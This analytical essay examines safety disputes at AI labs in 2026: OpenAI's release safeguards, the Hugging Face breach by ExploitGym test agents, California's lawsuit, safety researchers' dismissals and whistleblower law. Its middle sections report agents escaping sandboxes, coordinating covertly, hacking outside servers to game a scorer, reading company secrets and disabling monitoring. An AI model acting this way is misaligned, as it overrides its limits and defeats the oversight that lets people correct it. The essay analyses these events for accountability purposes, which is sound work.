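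OpenAI's interpretation of its safeguard rule for GPT-5.3-Codex also leaves some models covered by the rule. OpenAI clarified the rule only when following it would have been burdensome, which counts against the company. But no earlier model had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, so OpenAI may not have noticed the problem sooner. How it treats the next clearly autonomous model would be better evidence. Applying the safeguards even if that delayed the release would suggest that OpenAI had believed its own interpretation.

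The missing tiers don't fit any of these descriptions well. OpenAI hasn't publicly argued that the tiers don't apply to its models, so it isn't clearly scoping out, and it hasn't admitted a duty and refused to perform it. It may simply have written a document for regulators and failed to connect it to the process its staff use to prepare system cards. Such neglect can still be a violation, but OpenAI could correct it in days by publishing the tiers, if it has done the assessments.

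No public evidence on these releases points to concealment like Volkswagen's. The Midas Project found the gaps by reading documents that OpenAI had published. But a watchdog without access to a company's models or internal records could not have discovered a false test result.

### What the authorities and the staff have said

By early December 2026, no court or regulator had publicly found that an AI company had evaded a legally required test or safety report. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project can't take its complaint to court. In February, his office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

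The office has since become more active. It opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, and continued to monitor the industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November the state sued OpenAI over unsafe internal testing, but the cover of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

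The lack of a finding is weak evidence that the companies have complied. SB 53 was less than a year old, and the Commission had been able to enforce the EU's rules for only four months. Investigators also need time to get internal records, which matter most where a company claims to have done an assessment that it didn't publish.

There is no public evidence that safety staff at Google or OpenAI objected to any of these missing reports or safeguards. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the only internal view on record is from the Safety Advisory Group, which agreed with the company that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its staff prepared risk tiers for Astra or asked for time to do so. On present evidence, these are disputes between the companies and outside critics, and there may have been no conflict inside the companies. More evidence could emerge, because SB 53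 protects certain employees who report a violation.

According to the statement of facts that accompanied Volkswagen's guilty plea, engineers objected to the emissions software in 2006 and took the matter to a senior manager. He decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. This evidence took about a decade to emerge.

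## Safety shortcuts during training and internal testing

Most of the legal duties in those disputes applied when a company released a model. A check at release comes too late if the model causes harm earlier, while the company is training it, testing it or using it internally.

Suppose that in early May the staff testing Heron want to measure how much it could help a skilled hacker. They switch off its refusals, give it hacking tools and let it work on its own. Heron is now more dangerous than the product will be in June, and the review board hasn't seen it yet. Until the board meets, the public depends on the sandbox (a computing environment meant to isolate the model from other systems) and on whoever is monitoring the test and can stop it.

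A sandbox that holds in a small trial may fail in a large one. Companies test models as agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, a trial with 100 agents will almost certainly reveal no problem. With 20,000 agents, there is an 86% chance that at least one gets out, and if the agents can exchange messages, it can tell the others how.

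*Unsafe testing* means training or testing a model without adequate containment, monitoring or authority to stop the work. Extra testing time doesn't fix these problems and can increase the danger, because the model has longer to escape. Safety staff who ask for more tests may therefore add to the danger.

### What OpenAI was testing in July 2026

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August 2026. The company had been running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The research model did most of the damage. Only a few staff used it and the company never meant to release it, so a launch review would not have examined it.

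OpenAI ran the tests without several safeguards that it uses in its public products. It switched off the classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full capabilities. That is a good reason to remove the classifiers, but not to leave the models' written reasoning unmonitored, because a program that only reads the reasoning doesn't lower a model's score.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that this monitoring covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It improved those monitors with hindsight, so the ones available in July might have done worse. The cost of monitoring may help explain why the tests were not covered, but OpenAI has not given that reason.

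Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, criticised OpenAI for describing the attack as the work of an AI acting on its own. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The design of the test also made trouble more likely. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to break the rules of the test.

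Training had already encouraged similar behaviour. When agents lacked a tool they needed, they sometimes searched the surrounding systems for another way to finish the task. Some earned a reward for it, which made them more likely to do it again. The behaviour increased during training, but OpenAI did not discover this until it reviewed the records after the breach.

### The warnings that staff saw

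OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble on three occasions before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | An internal team observed this, but leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
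| 5 July | Signs of an administrator-level takeover of a software service that the agents used | Responders took the service offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July, after the attack | An alert about unusual activity involving internal accounts | Staff stopped the tests and linked them to the breach the next day |

One team saw the behaviour in May, but a reporting failure left the people who later had to respond unaware of it. Reporting failed again after responders found the message board on 27 June. OpenAI says the leaders handling the takeover eight days later didn't know about the board.

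The advice to continue the test on 27 June looks bad in hindsight, but the agents' task was to hack, so signs of hacking could easily look like signs that the test was working. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cited four people who said OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. One source said monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. OpenAI said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

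The decision to restart the tests on 7 July is harder to defend, because staff already knew about the takeover. They had blocked the flaw that made it possible and removed the agents' shared credentials, but by the next day agents had found another way to reach the internet. The fixes had not changed the models' tendency to look for ways around their restrictions.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which comes closer to admitting a mistake.

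### What the independent investigators found

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

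In its technical report, OpenAI described agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting the message board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had obtained each answer legitimately. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results. Better protection for the answers would probably not have prevented the attack.

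OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts and let them work at its offices for six days. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. OpenAI could remove confidential information, but the investigators stated that a note in the text marked any removal important to their conclusions.

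There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They acknowledged that it made errors and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception. Their report is still good evidence of what the agents did, but it provides almost no evidence about disagreements among OpenAI's staff, which were outside its scope.

### How OpenAI responded

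Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, still unaware that its own agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI took about a week to discover this.

By then the agents had also begun attacking OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An alert from that tool finally led staff to the agents the same day.

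OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It now requires reasoning monitors for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. On 27 June, staff had let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Now, when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

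OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. These rules could matter as much as the monitors, since on 27 June the company received an alert and investigated it, but the test carried on.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's existing rules required it to stop the work sooner. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that, on a plain reading of OpenAI's framework, the models seemed to have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which would have required the company to halt development. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the threshold. If Johnston is right, the test meant to measure the danger caused the harm before anyone acted on the result.

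The new measures did not end the problem. Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and its non-profit parent in San Francisco under laws older and broader than SB 53. He alleges unfair and unlawful business practices, partly because OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control. He also alleges that the company is a public nuisance under state law because its methods endanger critical infrastructure and the public.

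In the complaint, the California Attorney General calls the attack the predictable result of "an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He alleges that the company broke its own policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. He also alleges that it obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages to outsiders. No court has ruled on these claims.

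According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is alarming but hard to interpret without a description of each case, because the incidents could range from an agent briefly opening a forbidden web page to the attack on Hugging Face. The number of tests matters too, since the July experiments alone launched tens of thousands of agents. Bonta says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

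Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each and held both defendants responsible, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could find many more violations by counting misleading statements to users. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company more than the fines.

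OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, including detailed reports and stronger safeguards, and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. In the statement that Boone and Smalley quote, he does not address the figure of 80.

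Pusateri is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring it uses for public versions. Meta has reported a similar incident, and The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. OpenAI's culture is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. These companies compete with one another, so pressure to develop models quickly could be a common cause. But accidents elsewhere do not explain why OpenAI continued its tests after the warnings in June and July.

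A former employee's account gives some support to Bonta's claim that the attack was foreseeable. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, describes working there on what would happen once models could hack the infrastructure they ran on. Herbert-Voss called the problem very difficult to defend against and gave that as one reason for leaving to found a security company. This suggests that someone at OpenAI had anticipated the general danger, but it doesn't show that managers rejected a particular safeguard.

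### Whether staff warned and managers refused

No public document yet appears to show an OpenAI manager refusing an employee's request to stop these tests or monitor them more closely. OpenAI has admitted that an internal team saw forbidden behaviour in May, but has not said what the team recommended or to whom. On 27 June, the on-call staff themselves advised continuing. In the introduction to his complaint, Bonta alleges that the company "ignored or missed" the signs, which leaves open whether anyone chose to ignore them.

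The complaint also quotes current and former employees who warned that rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control. Their warning is about AI development in general. To show that a lab rejected a safety objection, it would need to concern a particular test or safeguard and to have reached someone with the power to act.

On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts in other states told OpenAI to preserve all "concerns, complaints, or recommendations" about additional safeguards for testing, including more human monitoring. This would cover any such objection. They also demanded protection for whistleblowers. If the records show that someone asked to monitor ExploitGym and was told the computing power was needed elsewhere, this known failure of communication would become a documented safety conflict.

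The lack of such a document is only weak evidence that nobody objected. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has given him little beyond public material and external messages, where an internal objection would not appear. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may also have made other employees less willing to speak.

### The dispute over unreleased models

Conflict about what to do with the next models is better documented. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports debates at both companies, based on accounts from more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some people wanted to keep new frontier models for internal use only, while others thought the companies should stop training new models altogether.

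Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought that executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were. The sources are anonymous, but their number makes it unlikely that Mills was reporting one person's grievance. The article describes a general debate and does not identify a model that executives approved over safety staff's objections.

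OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In Anthropic's view, its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. The company said it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and cited a recent delay in pretraining.

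Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but the model can still cause harm during the company's own work, where it may have fewer safeguards. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the labs often had not gone through much safety testing and ran without internal safeguards, according to Gioino. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests.

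A version of Heron with these protections might try to break into another system once in a million tasks, and an unprotected version once in 10,000. If customers gave the protected version 10 million tasks a month and staff gave the unprotected one 50,000, the company could expect ten attempts a month from customers' use and five from its own. Cancelling the launch would reduce the total from 15 to five. Adding the protections to internal work would prevent nearly all of the five internal attempts, but staff need to switch off some protections for certain tests to measure what they need to know.

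An internal model can also reach things that customers' models can't. The agents that read OpenAI's secrets were already inside its research systems. Boone reports that Bonta said OpenAI disclosed in October that internally deployed agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company that keeps its best model for its own staff may give it more of this access, because the model can help them build its successor. Executives would lose the revenue from a launch, but they would still have a reason to resist a delay because they could gain an advantage over rivals.

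Outsiders also learn less about a model that never launches, since SB 53 requires public reports only at deployment. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market. That duty may not have covered the research model behind most of the July attack. Staff who object to internal use may therefore have fewer outside allies than staff who object to a launch.

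Even the company may not know which of its unreleased models are still in use. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down. Six days later, they found another version still in use.

A lab can avoid these dangers by not training a model, but then its researchers can't study how such a model behaves or whether they can control it. After the breach, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold and used smaller ones to test its safeguards. The smaller runs are safer, but they may not show what a more capable model would do, so staff and executives can still disagree about when the evidence is good enough to resume the large one.

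## What happens to staff who object

An employee who loses an argument about safety can keep objecting or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these choices voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He had noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and so were most likely to complain, had switched to lorries.

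A lab can lose its critics through resignations. If ten of the 20 people testing a model would object to its launch and eight of those ten resign, the share of objectors falls from 50% to about 17%. An executive who then hears fewer complaints may conclude that the model has become safer.

But managers also have more reason to listen to an objector who might quit. In November 2023, Microsoft's job offers made the OpenAI staff's threat to resign believable, which helped bring Altman back. If staff would lose a lot by leaving, critics are more likely to stay, but managers can ignore them with less risk.

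The expected cost of objecting depends on how much an employee could lose and how likely she thinks she is to lose it. If a tester would forfeit $2 million in shares if fired, and thinks objecting carries a 2% risk of that, her expected cost is $40,000. If the company then fires a colleague who had objected, she may raise her estimate of the risk to 20%, which raises the expected cost to $400,000 even though no rule has changed.

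### Resignations and exit agreements in 2024

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities and that they had reached "a breaking point". He said that safety had taken a backseat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He did not name a model that OpenAI had released against advice, so his statement is evidence that they disagreed about priorities, but not that executives overruled safety staff on a release.

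Altman wrote of Leike that "he's right we have a lot more to do", in a post reproduced in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee, which VentureBeat described as an attempt to address safety concerns. Leike's objections probably had more force after he left than when he worked at the company. However, Sutskever, who led the team with him, left the same week, and OpenAI was also facing criticism on other subjects.

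Other people left OpenAI without explaining why. That May, Vox reported a possible reason for their silence. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents that carried his signature and gave the company the power to take back shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. It dropped the terms and released former employees from their promise not to criticize the company, except where the company had made a matching promise to them. The threat could have silenced people even if OpenAI never carried it out, so its statement doesn't show that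 the agreements were harmless.

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism of risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and independent experts. They also asked for protection for employees who go public after other routes have failed. The four current OpenAI employees all signed anonymously.

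Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the letter's signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. The lack of detail makes the letter less useful as evidence about any particular release. It counts less against the signatories' proposals, since confidentiality agreements could explain it.

Kokotajlo, a critic who had already left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff there working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August. He also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence. He couldn't explain every departure, but his account fits Hirschman's pattern, in which departures leave the remaining critics with fewer allies.

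OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers that April, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner, whose account thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*, said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said that when OpenAI fired him, it cited a memo he had sent directors criticising the company's security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

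### The October 2026 dismissals

A similar dispute began in autumn 2026 over Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can detect bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and both helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", and a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees made it popular.

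On 1 September, The Information published an article about the design of OpenAI's model Astra. The design reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected a leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says security staff called the three safety researchers into meetings that month. The security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

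OpenAI reportedly suspected the three safety researchers it fired of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of three outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. Some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

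OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers became public on 1 October. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quoted a spokesperson who said the three had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

The three staff members later gave separate explanations for their firing. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni wrote that the three lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

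On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source for The Information's article and said they had worked within the norms of the time. If those norms had changed, they argued, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They urged the company to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to honour its promise to host outside auditors. They feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR.

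OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers had disclosed. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It praised the researchers' work and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no more specific reason for the dismissals.

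On 22 October, the Journal reported that OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved app but said its use was not the sole reason for the firings. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of the month to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on new models until there was independent oversight. OpenAI continued to work with METR and invited it on site in November, along with other evaluators.

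### What the two sides agree on

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation into how they handled information. OpenAI hasn't disputed that outside contact was part of Korbak's job, and neither side appears to have denied the reports about Signal. They disagree on the following points.

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
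| Did they break clear rules? | Yes, in a pattern of violations | No, they followed the norms of the time | The written rules, and how OpenAI treated other staff who did the same things |
| Did they leak Astra's design? | It reportedly suspected this, but has not published any proof | They were not The Information's source | Surviving messages and Greenblatt's account of the chats |
| Did OpenAI fire Korbak for how he dealt with METR? | It has not linked the dismissals to METR | Korbak says OpenAI told him so | Notes from his dismissal meeting, and METR's record of what he shared |
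| Did Wang misuse an executive's email? | It has not described the incident publicly | She had permission and asked IT to remove her access | Her request to IT and the log of when she opened the account |

Even complete records might not reveal OpenAI's motive, because it could have punished people more harshly for a real violation if it disliked their views. The best test would be to compare them with other employees. For example, if 300 people at OpenAI had used unapproved apps for work and 15 of them campaigned on safety, the chance that three picked at random would all be campaigners is about 1 in 9,800. But OpenAI didn't choose at random. The leaked article was about the visibility of Astra's reasoning, so investigators had an innocent reason to start with the people who studied it.

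The petition is some evidence for OpenAI's account, since hundreds of employees signed its call for a slower pace and there is no public sign that the company punished them. But unlike most signatories, the three researchers also worked closely with outsiders, who can check what the company says. OpenAI could strengthen its case by describing the violations in general terms, without revealing anything about its models. It may be keeping quiet to protect the researchers' privacy or because it expects a lawsuit, but its statements so far give outsiders little reason to prefer its account.

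### Jacob Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months and gave up his shares. On 8 September he wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His warning was about the whole race to build more powerful AI, and he did not accuse Anthropic of skipping a particular test.

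Such a broad warning doesn't require confidential documents, so a company can't easily treat it as a leak. It is also hard for regulators to act on. A regulator who learns that Heron missed two weeks of testing can order the tests, but no single order would resolve Coxon's complaint. Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him about the danger, which made it harder to dismiss him as a newcomer who had misunderstood his colleagues.

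Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI, and Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems.

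Congressional leaders did much less. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

The New York City Council invited Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, to a hearing on 5 October. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to send representatives after the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that she could subpoena them. One council bill would pay whistleblowers part of any fine resulting from their reports, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

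The largest labs also endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, four days after Coxon's post. He may have influenced the timing, but the Hugging Face breach had already prompted a debate about slowing down. His clearest effect was on what politicians talked about, since none of the federal proposals Solender describes had become law.

### What the law protects

Most American employers can dismiss a worker for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid some reasons, but they mainly protect people who report illegal conduct. The signatories of the 2024 letter wrote that ordinary protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". Before SB 53, a company could probably have launched Heron without breaking the law, even if there was a 1% chance that it would help someone spread a pathogen. A tester who reported that risk might have had no protection.

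SB 53 partly fills this gap. Its whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a violation of the law. They may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. Both kinds of report are protected even if they turn out to be mistaken, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe them.

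The law also restricts protection to reports made to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists, the public or outside evaluators such as METR. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates and inform directors every quarter.

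These special rules probably don't cover an engineer who builds Heron's user interface and notices a danger. California's older whistleblower law may still protect her, because it covers employees in general who report suspected violations to the authorities or their managers. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so skipping a promised test can now be a violation. But the older law may not protect her if she reports a serious danger that involves no violation.

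SB 53 is well suited to cases where a company may have had more than one motive for a dismissal. An employee has to show that a protected report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. If Korbak, Wang or Balesni sued, they would first have to identify a protected report. Their chats with Greenblatt probably wouldn't qualify, but warnings to managers about a specific catastrophic danger might. The Journal's description of them campaigning inside OpenAI suggests that they raised concerns there, but doesn't show whether those concerns were specific enough.

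The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations or substantial dangers to regulators, Congress or their own managers. It would also stop companies from using contracts to take these rights away. The bill does not appear to have become law.

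Existing federal law offers staff some help. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from reporting to federal authorities. Securities rules forbid companies from obstructing such reports, even when the danger that worries the employee is unregulated. OpenAI said its policies safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures.

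Rewards like those proposed in New York could offset some of the financial risk. If the city recovered $1 million and paid the whistleblower 20%, she would get $200,000, half of the $400,000 that the tester in the earlier example expected to lose. She would get nothing if the danger she reported was legal, because there would be no fine to share.

### Confidentiality and outside evaluators

OpenAI has good reasons to control what its staff share, since rivals could copy Astra's design and criminals could exploit an unfixed flaw in its defences. Free Press Journal reported that police had arrested an OpenAI engineer a few weeks earlier for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. That case had no reported connection with the three researchers, but it helps explain why the company was worried about insiders.

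Safety work itself produces information that is dangerous to disclose. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system for three weeks in July and August and found vulnerabilities. An attacker or a model that came across a description of these vulnerabilities could use it to avoid detection. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed the ones affecting systems in use, but METR had not checked the repairs.

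Evaluators need candid staff because the company otherwise chooses what they see. On 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI, citing reporting that the company may have limited the independent audit of the Hugging Face breach. Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that for now the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. An employee can help by telling an evaluator which records to request. Suggesting the network alert of 27 June, for example, would reveal nothing about how a model works.

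Disappearing messages are harder to defend than the contact itself, because they prevent a company from checking whether an employee shared a secret and an innocent employee from proving that she didn't. In August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve records of staff concerns about safeguards in testing. If later chats contained such concerns, OpenAI had a legal reason to object to their deletion.

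Staff will not speak candidly to an evaluator if their managers can read every message. OpenAI could have the board's Safety and Security Committee control the full record of these messages and let managers see it only if the committee finds evidence of a leak. The company would also need to give staff a written list of off-limits subjects, such as model designs and unrepaired flaws, before they talk to evaluators. If OpenAI later accused someone of breaking the rules, the committee could check the messages against the list before anyone lost a job.

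## Which features of an organisation make these conflicts more or less likely

Many arrangements affect how safety staff and executives deal with each other, including who controls staff messages, who sets testers' pay, who allocates computing power and who can stop a launch. Any of these may change how often the two sides disagree, how well they settle disagreements and whether outsiders hear about them. A company settles a disagreement well if the decision-maker hears the objection undistorted and answers it with relevant evidence, whether or not the launch goes ahead.

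A company policy can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. If Heron's maker hires 20 more testers, they will find more faults and ask for more delays, so conflict will increase even as launches become safer. If it gives testers a trusted way to reach the directors, fewer of them will need to call a journalist, and outsiders will hear of fewer disputes. The number of known disputes at a company is therefore a poor measure of its safety.

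### xAI's small safety team

In 2025, outsiders heard of far fewer internal safety disputes at Elon Musk's xAI than at OpenAI. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of that year, while similar teams at rivals had dozens. Herald Corp, citing The Information, put the team at about six people late in the year, but added that it had since shrunk.

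A small safety team could go without public objections simply because it has few members who might object. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of objecting publicly in a given year. A team of 60 would produce at least one public objection in about 95% of years, and a team of three in about 14%, even if the executives behaved identically.

According to Siddiqui and colleagues, safety staff at X, Musk's social network, repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. The staff found it hard to work out which xAI team to contact. In early December 2025, three senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour announced their departures. xAI built its image editor into X that same month. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that xAI's chatbot Grok then generated 3 million sexualised images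 in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok, and that the company immediately fixed faults when users tricked Grok. He and xAI did not answer the Post's detailed questions. MadRobot reports in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) that New Mexico has sued Musk and his companies, alleging that they ignored staff warnings.

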